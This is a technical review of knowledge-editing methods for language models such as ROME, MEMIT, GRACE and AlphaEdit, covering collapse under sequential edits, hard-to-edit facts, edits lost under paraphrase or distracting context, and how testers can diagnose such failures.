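The table leaves out MEND, which scored zero throughout. FT-M averaged 40.5% on the edited questions. Yang and colleagues report an average of 9.3% for all the other methods, but their figures give that average only if FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is about 2.8%.

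Similar failure rates can have different causes. ROME's score in Llama-2 fell from 58.5% with single edits to 0.1% once edits accumulated. Almost none of the unrelated answers survived either, so the edits had severely damaged the model. GRACE did just as badly with single edits but left every unrelated answer unchanged, so its edits fail in this test from the start without damaging the model. In Llama-3, FT-M got 22.9% of the edited facts right while preserving only 0.4% of the unrelated answers, which shows that edited facts can survive in a damaged model.

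Edits that score low at the end of a sequence may have failed immediately, or they may have worked and then been lost. To find out which, Yang and colleagues divided 100 questions into five batches of 20, edited Llama-3-8b with MEMIT one batch at a time, and retested all the earlier batches after each step. Both happened, since the first batch did well initially and then declined sharply, and later batches did worse from the start.

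If the tester has only the final model, comparing old and recent edits gives a rougher answer. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the first and last quarters of a sequence of edits. With fine-tuning, the recent edits scored considerably higher, which points to forgetting. With WISE, both quarters scored similarly low, which suggests interference among the stored edits. But those edits might also have failed from the start, and ruling that out would require testing each one right after it was made.

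Newer methods can make far more edits before they fail. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trace the collapse to growth in the edited weights. Many locate-then-edit methods use a version of this update for edit number t:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + r_t k_t^\top \bigl(k_t k_t^\top + K_{\text{past}}K_{\text{past}}^\top + K_0 K_0^\top\bigr)^{-1}$$

Here r_t is the change required for the new fact, K₀ holds the keys of original knowledge, and K_past holds the keys of earlier edits. Older methods leave out K_past. In the worst case their weights grow linearly with the number of edits, and in practice the methods deteriorate within a few hundred edits. Including K_past makes the worst-case growth logarithmic, and methods that do so can last for thousands of edits.

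Liu, Liu and colleagues derive a third rule, under which the weights after each edit are the same as if all the edits so far had been made in one batch. This puts a fixed limit on the growth. With this rule, MEMIT's success on CounterFact in Qwen3-8B was 98.8% after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000, and the MMLU score fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%.

MEMIT's collapse in the experiment by Yang and colleagues is therefore not inevitable, though the two results aren't directly comparable. Liu, Liu and colleagues count an edit as successful if the target, usually a single token, is the most probable output. Paraphrase success was also only about 50%, and the locality score was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000.

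Weight growth can serve as a warning sign during a long series of edits. With the version of MEMIT that includes K_past, the size of the weights rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as editing success and general language ability dropped. Other internal measures may change too late to give a warning. According to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), editing success and general ability deteriorated quickly after round 10 of editing, but a measure of how well the weights kept their main structure dropped sharply only after about round 15.

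### Facts that resist editing

Some edits fail even on a fresh model. Pan and colleagues looked for predictors in RealTimeQA, a collection of questions about the news. They grouped about 2,000 questions in three ways: by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, by whether the model could already give the target answer, and by question word. These are success rates for LLaMA-3.1 (8B), as percentages:

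| Method | Famous subject | Little-known subject | Target unknown to the model | Target already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 36 | 31 | 35 | 30 |
| MEMIT | 48 | 42 | 49 | 42 |
| AlphaEdit | 88 | 82 | 88 | 84 |

The effects went in the same directions in LLaMA-3.2 (3B). The result for famous subjects makes sense if the model has a clearer internal representation of them, as Pan and colleagues suggest. Their test doesn't establish their other conclusion, that overwriting an established belief is harder than adding a new fact. They count a fact as "known" if the model can already produce the target, so there may be no old answer to overwrite. Oddly, fine-tuning succeeded on only 30% of the facts that the model could answer beforehand. Damage to the model is a plausible reason, since fine-tuned models also scored lowest on general reasoning.

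Edits to "which" questions tended to have low success rates. AlphaEdit succeeded on 70% of them in LLaMA-3.1, against 79% of "why" questions. These figures must come from different data or runs than the table above, because every question type scored below both the famous and the little-known groups. The pattern also varies with the method, and for MEMIT on LLaMA-3.2, "where" questions did best, at 93%.

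All these effects are much smaller than that of the choice of method, which changes success by around 50 points. An obscure subject or a "which" question may explain a few extra failures in a large set, but neither is a good explanation for any particular failure.

Huang and colleagues edited only facts that each model got wrong. For their benchmark, HalluEditBench, they took 143,557 facts from Wikidata in nine domains, removed questions with more than one right answer, and put the rest to Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. Each model got between about 12,600 and 14,400 questions wrong. The researchers sampled around 2,000 of these errors per model, so that the success rate before editing was zero.

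FT-M corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama2-7B and Mistral, though it had scored almost 100% on three older datasets in Llama2-7B. MEMIT's score fell similarly. The drop can't be due to models already knowing many answers in the older datasets, a problem Huang and colleagues stress. Llama2-7B scored 37.5% on ZsRE before editing and 99.98% after FT-M. Even if every remaining failure were on a fact the model originally got wrong, FT-M would have corrected over 99.9% of the facts it originally got wrong. The new facts must be harder to edit, the grading must be stricter, or both.

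Success also varied by domain and model, particularly for FT-L. So to estimate how often edits will fail on medical facts in one model, for example, a tester needs a sample of that model's own medical errors.

### The edit, the method or the model

The tester should check for damage to the whole model first, because a damaged model can fail on any question. The strongest evidence is that the model now fails many unedited questions it used to answer correctly, across many subjects, and also scores lower on a general test such as MMLU. In that case, the tester can learn little about the edit from the wrong answer, and the remedy is to go back to an undamaged copy of the model. Wrong answers about only one subject suggest a local problem, such as interference between edits.

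If the model is sound, the next step is to make the edit alone in a fresh copy of the original model and ask the original question:

- If the edit works there, the fact and the method are compatible. The original failure came from something later, such as another edit to the same subject or fine-tuning, and retesting saved copies of the model in order will show when the answer changed.
- If it fails there but another method succeeds, the first method can't handle this fact with its current settings. This condemns the single edit.
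- If several methods fail, the request itself may be at fault. The question may be ambiguous, for instance, or the editor may have marked the wrong words as the subject.

One failure is not enough to reject a method, since a method that works 90% of the time still fails on one fact in ten. The evidence against it is strong when it fails on many varied facts, each edited into a fresh copy of the model, and other methods succeed on the same facts. Even then, the implementation may be at fault. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's poor reputation to how earlier researchers set it up. They departed from ordinary training, which makes repeated passes over all the facts in small batches. Fine-tuning became competitive once it followed that procedure.

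The verdict also holds only under the test's conditions. GRACE came last in the realistic test by Yang and colleagues but first of seven methods at correcting errors on HalluEditBench. This is probably because HalluEditBench repeats the question used for the edit, which GRACE can recognise, while the realistic test puts an instruction before the question.

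## Diagnosing edits that are lost under paraphrase

Suppose the edited model answers "Horacio Coppola" to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and "Walter Gropius" to "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?". The first answer rules out several causes of the second error because it shows that the model can write the whole target and that the editing method can handle this fact. The tester has to find out why the edit has less effect on the second question, or why the old answer is harder to displace there.

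### How strongly an edit acts on a new prompt

With the original wording, the edited layer receives the stored key k, and ROME's update changes its output by the full difference v* − Wk. With a paraphrase the layer receives a different key, k′. Multiplying ROME's update by k′ gives

$$\Delta k' = \alpha(k')\,(v^* - Wk), \qquad \alpha(k') = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} k'}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The output moves in the same direction as before, but only by a fraction α of the distance. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* calls this fraction the trigger strength. The same fraction measures how much two edits to one subject interfere, though a close match is harmful in that case and desirable for a paraphrase.

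The matrix C⁻¹ whitens the keys, where C measures how large ordinary keys are in each direction. Whitening multiplies a key by C^(−1/2) so that ordinary keys have the same average size in every direction. The trigger strength is the inner product of the two whitened keys divided by the squared length of the whitened stored key.

In a two-dimensional example, the stored key is (3, 4) after whitening, so its squared length is 9 + 16 = 25. A paraphrase with the whitened key (4, 3) has a trigger strength of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, so the edit acts on it almost fully. For a paraphrase with the whitened key (3, 0), the trigger strength is only 9/25 = 0.36.

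Without whitening, the trigger strength would be much higher than 0.36. Suppose ordinary keys measure about 10 units in the first direction and 1 in the second. Before whitening, the stored key was then (30, 4) and the paraphrase's key was (30, 0). These look nearly identical, and their trigger strength would be 900/916, or 0.98. But almost every key has a large first component, so sharing one is poor evidence that two prompts concern the same subject.

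A trigger strength of 0.36 doesn't always mean a wrong answer. That also depends on the margin m, the log probability of the target minus that of the old answer. If the rest of the network responds roughly linearly, then

$$m_{\text{edited}}(q') \approx m_{\text{unedited}}(q') + \alpha(k')\,G(q')$$

where G(q′) is the rise in the margin that the full new value would produce with wording q′. Suppose the margin is −6 for both Stern questions before the edit, and G is 8 for both. On the original wording the margin rises to +2, and the model names Coppola. With a trigger strength of 0.96, the paraphrase reaches about +1.7 and also succeeds. With 0.36 it reaches only −3.1, and the old answer stays ahead. The paraphrase needs a trigger strength above 0.75.

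This is a rough guide because real networks aren't linear, but it separates the possible causes of a lost edit: the new key may match badly, the new value may work less well with the new wording, or the old answer may have a larger lead before the edit. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use other matrices in place of C, and MEMIT needs a match in each edited layer, but the reasoning is much the same.

### Which rewordings change the key

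In a left-to-right model, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The key comes from the last token of the subject, so the words after the subject can't affect it. "Grete Stern was married to" and "Grete Stern had a husband named" therefore give the same key. The two Stern questions give different keys because one has "To whom was" before the name and the other has "Who was the spouse of". Using another name for the subject should change the key most, since the key comes from the name's own tokens.

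In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the match between whitened keys in LLaMA-2 for 100 CounterFact facts, scaled so that the original prompt scored 1.0. When they used another name for the subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", the match generally fell below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. When they added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text, the match was between 0.2 and 0.9.

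They then tested ROME on 400 other facts, counting an edit as successful if the target was the most probable answer. The edits succeeded on 100% of the original prompts, 90% of those with the long added text and 61% of those with a renamed subject. So a weak match is often enough. If most renamed subjects have a match below 0.4, the new value must often be much stronger than the original wording requires.

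Yan and colleagues also shuffled the tokens within each subject's name, which cut ROME's success to 13%. This result is hard to count against the method, because a scrambled name no longer identifies anyone.

Accepting looser matches can apply an edit to unrelated text, because that text can have a similar key. In one case, the key for Michael Jordan was close to the key of a passage about basketball assists that ended in "Kobe". An edit that acts on every roughly similar key would change what the model writes about other players.

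### GRACE and the bare question

GRACE shows what happens when the match is all or nothing, since its edits have no effect unless it recognises the input.

Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8b the exact questions used for editing, let it generate freely, cut its answers to the length of the target answer and had a second model judge them. GRACE scored 99.2% on the bare questions but 0.3% when the same questions came with a short instruction and a question-and-answer format. The unedited model had answered all these questions wrong, so 0.3% is about what we'd expect without an edit. The same change in prompt lowered ROME's score from 95.4% to 78.3%.

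This isn't strictly paraphrase loss, because the question didn't change, but it is a clear case because a bad paraphrase can't be the cause. Teacher forcing, the usual test, hides much of the problem. With the instruction in place, GRACE had a token-match score of 41.2% under teacher forcing but only 3.6% in free generation. Almost all of its apparent success came from the tokens that the tester supplied.

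### A good match and still a wrong answer

An edit can also fail when the keys match perfectly. The editor fits the new value to the original wording. When a paraphrase has different words after the subject, the attention patterns change, and the same value may have less effect.

The best evidence for this comes from LLaDA, a diffusion model. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* compares two ways of fitting a value in LLaDA, each using 14 versions of the edited statement. In the "single-view" set, only the text around the statement varies, with openings such as "According to records". The other set replaces six of these versions with ones that hide part of the relation's wording, so the value can't depend on every word of it. Paraphrase success on CounterFact was 53.7% with the single-view set and 66.9% with the more varied one.

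The researchers measured trigger strength directly on 1,000 edits from another dataset, BAKE. On paraphrases, it averaged 0.61 for single-view edits and 0.62 for edits with the full range of versions, while the average margin of the target over the old answer rose from 1.5 to 3.3. Since trigger strength barely changed, the improvement must have come mostly through the value.

The paper's own theory had predicted something else. Split the stored whitened key into a part μ that all wordings of the fact share and a part ν, at right angles to it, that belongs to one wording. The average trigger strength over all wordings is then

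$$\bar\alpha = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\nu\rVert^2} = \frac{1}{1+\beta^2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lVert\nu\rVert}{\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

A measured value of 0.61 implies that β is about 0.8, so the wording-specific part is almost as large as the shared part. Averaging the key over varied wordings should remove most of ν and bring the trigger strength close to 1, but it stayed at 0.62. Perhaps statements with hidden words don't resemble real paraphrases closely enough. The measurement may also have missed a change, because it used the position in each prompt where the edit acted most strongly.

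The 0.61 figure doesn't apply to left-to-right models. In LLaDA, attention works in both directions, and the first layer already mixes the relation's wording into the subject's position. Rewording the relation therefore changes the key whether the words come before or after the subject.

The value may matter in left-to-right models too. Yan and colleagues built an add-on that moves the keys of renamed subjects towards the stored key. It raised ROME's success from 61% to 88% on the renamed subjects used to train the add-on, but only from 63.8% to 66.9% on ordinary paraphrases. If bad key matches were the main reason for the failures on those paraphrases, we'd expect a larger gain.

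### Context that favours the old answer

In ordinary use, questions rarely arrive alone. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, tested what happens when a short sentence comes before the prompt. One of their edits changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, and a sentence that names the old answer says that he started playing basketball in high school. Other sentences use words that Wikidata links to the subject, the old answer or the target. An edit passed if the model wrote the target within 50 tokens and didn't write the old answer. These are the results for 1,000 MEMIT edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

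| Sentence before the prompt | Edits that passed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9 |
| Names the subject | 86.4 |
| Names something linked to the subject | 82.2 |
| Names something linked to the old answer | 72.7 |
| Names the old answer | 46.4 |
| Names the target | 93.6 |

The 46.4% probably overstates the damage a little, because a model might reasonably write "soccer, not basketball" after a sentence about basketball, and this would be counted as a failure under the rule. The 93.6% is weak evidence of a robust edit, because the unedited model passed 40.1% of the time when the sentence named the target.

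The content of the sentence matters more than its presence. In another test, with a limit of 10 tokens, MEMIT passed 92.4% of the time after random sentences and 86.5% after sentences linked to the old answer. These rates fell to 87.4% and 73.9% when the sentence came in the user's turn of a chat. Park and colleagues suspect that chat training makes models rely more on what the user writes.

This looks mainly like a problem with the starting margin. A sentence about basketball makes "basketball" more likely before the edit, so the edit has to overcome a larger margin. The attention measurements fit this explanation, because the model attends to the linked word far more often than expected by chance as it writes its answer. A tester can check this by giving the unedited model the same prompt with and without the sentence.

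### Paraphrase scores on three datasets

How often edits seem to survive rewording depends heavily on the dataset. Yang and colleagues report these averages over their editing methods and three models, as percentages:

| Dataset | Original, usual test | Paraphrase, usual test | Original, realistic test | Paraphrase, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6 | 79.2 | 43.8 | 40.0 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 77.9 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
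| CounterFact | 96.5 | 40.5 | 55.7 | 28.3 |

On ZsRE and QAEdit, rewording lowers the score by only about four points in the realistic test, presumably because most edits that fail on the paraphrase already failed on the original wording. On CounterFact, rewording halves the score.

Part of the gap in the usual test comes from partial credit. ZsRE answers often have several tokens, and teacher forcing lets a model get some of them right without the edit. GRACE rarely recognises a paraphrase, so its paraphrase scores roughly indicate the size of this effect. They were between 26% and 35% on ZsRE but between 1% and 11% on CounterFact, where nearly every target is a single token.

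But partial credit can't explain most of the gap. In the realistic test, which gives no partial credit, ROME on Llama-3-8b still scored 78.9% on ZsRE paraphrases and 49.1% on CounterFact paraphrases.

The form of the prompts is a more likely reason. ZsRE prompts are questions, while CounterFact prompts are the start of a statement for the model to continue. "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" needs a name as its answer. But a model can continue "Grete Stern's husband was" with "a photographer", which is true and fits the edit but doesn't contain the target. If this happens often, letting the model write more should help. It did for ROME and MEMIT on Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, whose CounterFact paraphrase scores were two to seven points higher in the realistic test than in the usual one. On ZsRE, the same methods and models lost at least 14 points. The realistic test also adds an instruction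 to answer the question, which may have contributed.

Many CounterFact paraphrases also begin with an unrelated sentence, which changes the subject's key. This probably matters less, because random text did little harm in the other experiments.

Paraphrase scores also depend heavily on the scoring rule. ROME passed 99.1% of CounterFact paraphrases in the GPT-J test by Meng, Bau and colleagues, where the target only had to be more probable than the old answer. A paraphrase score therefore means little unless the dataset and scoring rule are known.

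The scores also give only a lower limit on how many working edits fail under paraphrase. On QAEdit with Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME scored 58.5% on the original wordings and 41.1% on the paraphrases. So at least 17.4% of all edits worked on the original wording but failed on the paraphrase, which is 30% of those that worked. That share could be as high as 100%, because the edits that passed on the paraphrases may not be the ones that passed on the original wordings.

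### What fitting one wording leaves open

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, argue that an edit made with one wording can't guarantee anything about other prompts. They have in mind questions that take several steps of reasoning, but the argument covers paraphrases just as well. It goes as follows:

1. The editor receives one text, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married? Horacio Coppola", and adjusts the model until it fits that text.
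2. The paraphrase "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" doesn't occur in the text, so the model's answer to it has no effect on how well the model fits.
3. Two models can therefore fit the edit equally well, while one answers the paraphrase with "Horacio Coppola" and the other with "Walter Gropius". The editing objective can't tell them apart.
4. Which of these models results from the edit depends on other things, including what the original model had learned, which weights the method may change and even the learning rate.

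The argument is sound, but it only shows that paraphrases *can* fail. In the same paper, ROME and MEMIT scored between 95% and 99% on paraphrases in the EVOKE benchmark, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. These scores may be generous, since the unedited models already scored between 8% and 16%, which suggests that the scoring compares probabilities. Even so, something other than the objective clearly makes most edits carry over to new wordings. In a left-to-right model, one obvious candidate is the subject's key, which many wordings share.

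Step 4 also has support. In Llama-3.1-8B, MEND and ROME fitted the edits about equally well, scoring 99.1% and 100% on the original wordings, but on paraphrases MEND scored 77.6% and ROME 99.2%. Ye and colleagues made a smaller change, lowering a learning rate in MEMIT from 0.5 to 0.01. The edits fitted as well as before, but the model's answers to other questions about the same subjects changed.

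A perfect score on the original wording doesn't show that an edit survives paraphrase. Even a high paraphrase score may not mean the model learned the fact, since a model that answers "Horacio Coppola" to every question about Stern would also score well.

### Choosing and checking paraphrases

A good set of paraphrases changes one thing at a time, so that a failure points to a cause:

- Words after the subject: "Grete Stern was married to" becomes "Grete Stern had a husband named". The key stays the same in a left-to-right model, so a loss points to the value or the starting margin.
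- Words before the subject: "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" becomes "What was the name of the man who married Grete Stern?".
- The name: "Slovenia" becomes "Republic of Slovenia".
- Context: one version has an unrelated sentence before the question, and another has a sentence that mentions the old answer.
- Form: a question becomes a statement to complete.

"Who was Horacio Coppola's wife?" doesn't belong in the set. It asks for the fact in the other direction, which a model stores separately.

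Language models can write paraphrases quickly, but they tend to copy the question too closely or change its meaning. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several models in *Hallucination-R1*. Qwen3-4B kept the meaning 98.3% of the time, but its paraphrases were mostly near-copies, with a diversity score of 0.40. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for diversity but kept the meaning only 64.7% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, did well on both, keeping the meaning 96.4% of the time and scoring 0.88 for diversity.

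Even at 96.4%, about one paraphrase in 28 is bad. A bad paraphrase can make an edit look lost when the model has correctly answered a different question. The tester should therefore check every paraphrase before seeing any answers. A person or a second model compares the paraphrase with the original question and decides whether every right answer to one would also be right for the other. "Who was Grete Stern's partner?" fails this check because a partner need not be a husband. A model judge makes mistakes, so someone should read a sample of its decisions.

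The tester can also check whether a paraphrase is clear enough by writing the new fact ("Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola") above the question and giving both to the unedited model. If the model still can't answer, the wording or the format is probably at fault.

### How many paraphrases to use

For one important edit, a single paraphrase is a weak test. Suppose an edit fails on a share f of reasonable wordings. If the tester draws n of them independently, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

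$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If an edit fails on 20% of wordings (f = 20%), one paraphrase has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, five have a 67% chance and ten have an 89% chance. Ten correct answers out of ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an edit that fails on about a quarter of wordings. Paraphrases from one template resemble each other, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent ones. Ten to twenty varied paraphrases are sensible for an edit that people will rely on.

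When evaluating an editing method, testing more facts usually helps more than testing more paraphrases of each fact. Testing 300 facts with two paraphrases each gives a more reliable average than testing 30 facts with 20 paraphrases each, because answers about the same fact tend to be right or wrong together.

The number of paraphrases also affects what counts as success. Yu and colleagues gave the unedited Qwen3-8B up to eight paraphrases of each question in SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 21.2% of the individual paraphrases correctly. It answered every paraphrase correctly for 6.1% of the questions and at least one for 38.3%. A report should give the success rate on individual paraphrases, the share of facts with every paraphrase right, and the number of paraphrases per fact.

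### Allowing for ordinary inconsistency

Unedited models also sometimes answer incorrectly when a question is reworded. Yu and colleagues paraphrased SimpleQuestions items that each model had answered correctly, and counted a failure only if a judge agreed that the meaning was the same. With one paraphrase per question, GPT-5 got 9.9% wrong and LLaMA-3.1-8B got 34.8%. With five, GPT-5 gave at least one wrong answer for 26.0% of the questions and LLaMA-3.1-8B did so for 71.1%.

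These rates are higher than a tester would normally see, because the researchers trained the paraphrase generator to find wordings that cause errors. The rates can't serve as a baseline for ordinary paraphrases, but they show that testers need one.

The tester can measure a baseline on the same model. For this, they take facts that the unedited model answers correctly in the original wording, with similar relations and answer lengths to the edited ones, and reword them in the same ways. Let L₀ be the share of these known facts that the unedited model loses, and L₁ the share of working edits that the edited model loses. Then

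$$S = \frac{1-L_1}{1-L_0}$$

compares how well the edits survive with how well ordinary knowledge survives. If the edited model loses 40% of its edits and the unedited model loses 15% of its known facts, S is 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. The edits survive rewording about 71% as often as facts from the original training. If S is close to 1, the model is inconsistent in general, and a better editing method may not help much.

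### Tracing a single loss

For a method like ROME, the tester can compute the trigger strength from the stored key, the new prompt's key and C. They also need the margin on both wordings, before and after the edit. In the Stern example, the margin on the original wording rises by 8. Suppose it rises by only 2.9 on the paraphrase, from −6 to −3.1, which is 36% of the full rise. If the trigger strength is also about 0.36, the bad match explains the whole loss. If it is 0.96, the value is the more likely cause.

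| Trigger strength | Rise in the margin | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Small | The new key doesn't match the stored one | Restore the original name, then the original text before it |
| High | Small | The new value works badly with this wording | Keep everything up to the subject and vary the words after it |
| High | Large, but the old answer is still ahead | The old answer starts further ahead with this wording | Ask the unedited model both versions, and remove text that suggests the old answer |
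| High | Large, with the target ahead of the old answer | A different answer wins, or a later token goes wrong | Read the output and find the first wrong token |

A tester without access to the keys can change the original wording into the paraphrase one step at a time and note which step changes the answer. With GRACE or WISE, it is simpler to check whether the lookup classified the prompt as an edited question.

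### Varied wordings as a repair

If the value depends too much on one wording, the natural fix is to fit it to several. MEMIT does this to a small extent by adding openings that start with words like "The" or "Because" before the prompt. Park and colleagues replaced these with openings made from the subject, the old answer and the target, which distract the model more. They also added a penalty that keeps the model's internal states similar across the openings.

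In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new openings alone raised paraphrase success from 73.2% to 79.1%, and adding the penalty brought it to 79.7%. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the openings alone didn't help, but the openings and penalty together raised success from 72.3% to 77.1%. The gain in Llama-3 was larger when the context named the old answer, with success rising from 46.4% to 55.4%.

Edits that insert a whole passage need a similar repair. According to *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), a model trained on a passage may recall a later fact only when given the earlier sentences, which a short question doesn't supply. The paper's method trains the model to make the same predictions whether the fact follows the full passage or only a short prompt.

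In diffusion models, adding text before and after the statement helps edits hold under paraphrase. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that LLaDA's paraphrase success on CounterFact was 38.2% without added text, 49.4% with openings only, and 67.9% with the most varied set of openings and endings. The added text slightly lowered the score on neighbouring subjects, from 76.1% to 73.7%.

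Most of this improvement may disappear when the model has to write the answer itself. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model merely gives the target a higher probability than the old answer. On QAEdit, where the models wrote their own answers to paraphrased questions, hiding parts of the relation during editing raised the share of fully correct answers from 11.7% to just 12.6% for LLaDA and from 16.5% to 20.2% for Dream. A combined repair that also fits half-finished answers does better.

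Training on paraphrases can also make a model's answers more consistent in general. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reworded SimpleQuestions items. The share of questions it answered correctly in every paraphrase rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The model seems to have become more consistent on questions it could already answer in some wordings, without learning many new facts. Yu and colleagues didn't test edited facts, so it isn't clear whether the same training would keep an edit from being lost under paraphrase.

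Any test of such a repair needs wordings the editor never used. The add-on from Yan and colleagues raised ROME's success by 27 points on the alternative names in its training data, but by only 13 points on new ones.

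## Checking edits that pass the paraphrase test

An edited model can name Horacio Coppola in reply to every paraphrase of the question about Grete Stern's husband and still have a faulty edit. The paraphrases all mention Stern and have the same right answer, so a model that writes "Horacio Coppola" whenever Stern comes up would pass. A model that goes back to "Walter Gropius" when someone mentions Gropius would also pass. To catch these failures, testers need to ask questions that aren't paraphrases.

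### Other questions about the same subject

Ye and colleagues tested for the first failure with the 1,489 false edits in the EVOKE benchmark, making each one in a fresh model. One edit changes where the musician Spike Hughes comes from, from London to Philadelphia. The prompt "The profession of Spike Hughes is" keeps the subject and changes the relation, while "Max Mosley originates from" does the reverse. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the target a higher probability than the correct answer, as a percentage:

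| Method | Same subject, other relation | Other subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.2 | 92.2 |
| MEND | 26.0 | 60.1 |
| ROME | 57.4 | 15.5 |
| MEMIT | 72.9 | 18.3 |

MEMIT's figure for the same subject was 70.3% in Mistral-7B and 75.3% in Qwen3.5-9B. The usual locality test on CounterFact uses prompts about other subjects with the same relation, so it misses most of this effect.

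This happens because ROME and MEMIT attach the new value to the subject's name, and nothing in the fitting restricts it to questions about origin. The learning rate also matters. At MEMIT's usual rate, the fitted vectors are far larger than the model's normal internal states, even after MEMIT caps their size. Lowering the rate brought them into the normal range and reduced the shortcut more than using MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT designed to prevent this problem.

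These percentages come from comparing two probabilities, so they don't show that the model would usually give Hughes's profession as "Philadelphia". To check that, the tester should let the model answer freely.

For the Stern edit, good questions are "Where was Grete Stern born?" and "Who taught Grete Stern photography?". The second is the harder test because its answer is also a person, so "Horacio Coppola" would be a plausible reply. The tester should use only questions that the unedited model answers correctly. If the edited model answers them with "Horacio Coppola", its paraphrase score is poor evidence that it has learned about the marriage.

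### Prompts that mention the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the target to a plain prompt but the old answer when certain text comes first. They tried three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question about the old fact. If an edit replaces Joe Biden with Donald Trump as US president, the question is "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?". These are the percentages of CounterFact cases in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer:

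| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These figures don't measure how often a typical edit fails, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which the old answer had already returned after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND. The ranking of methods also changes with the model. With the Wikipedia summary, MEMIT's rate was 34.5% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 74.2% in the 14B version. Park and colleagues didn't select for failures, so their results are a better guide to ordinary edits. They found that a sentence naming the old answer roughly halved MEMIT's success.

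To find out where the old answer came from, Xie and colleagues ran an edited model on the same prompt with and without the opening text. They copied internal states from the run with the text into the run without it, one layer at a time, and checked the final probabilities. Copying the state at the subject's last token in the early layers made the target less likely. Copying the state at the prompt's last token in the later layers had a larger effect and made the old answer more likely than the target.

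They then looked at what each part of the network contributed at that last token. The feed-forward parts lowered the old answer's probability, but some of the later attention layers raised it sharply. Each attention layer is made up of units called heads. In Llama-3 edited with ROME, switching off the heads that contributed most lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised the target's probability only from 16.5% to 20.7%. These heads are therefore part of the cause, but even without them the old answer was still more likely than the target.

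Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads hold the original knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the heads copy a name from the prompt, since all three kinds of opening text contain or describe the old answer. Xie and colleagues also found similar heads when a model recalled information it had been trained to forget. In that case the triggering text was an optimised string that didn't have to name the answer. This counts against pure copying, but the result comes from only 50 examples and a different kind of change to the model.

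A tester can separate the two explanations by running the prompt twice, once after a sentence about Walter Gropius and once after a similar sentence about Diego Rivera. If the model answers "Walter Gropius" the first time but still names Coppola the second time, it probably retains a trace of the old fact. If it repeats the name from the added sentence both times, its answers are easily swayed by the prompt.

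### Choosing between the old answer and the target

Gu and colleagues designed a multiple-choice test in which one option is the unedited model's answer and another is the target answer. Some versions add a third option, "I am uncertain". The researchers call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the target answer in a free response but doesn't choose it from the list.

They made 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of three editors: AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, which needs neither a trained editing network nor a marked subject. In free generation, the edited models matched the target exactly in 78.0%, 72.5% and 58.5% of cases respectively. The table shows how often each model chose the target from the options, as a percentage, with and without a short passage before the question:

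| Passage before the question | No edit | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| Supports the old answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Supports the target | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Supports a third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

AlphaEdit did about as well in multiple choice as in free generation. RLEdit did much worse, and its model chose the target only eight percentage points more often than the unedited model. If both tests covered the same facts, at least 31% of RLEdit's edits led the model to produce the target in free generation but not to choose it in multiple choice.

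The passages strongly affected every model, including the unedited one. When a passage supported the old answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the target only 5.9% of the time. Gu and colleagues see this as a sign that edited memories are fragile. But users often want a model to follow a passage in the prompt, and the unedited model did so too, so a low score here is weak evidence against an edit.

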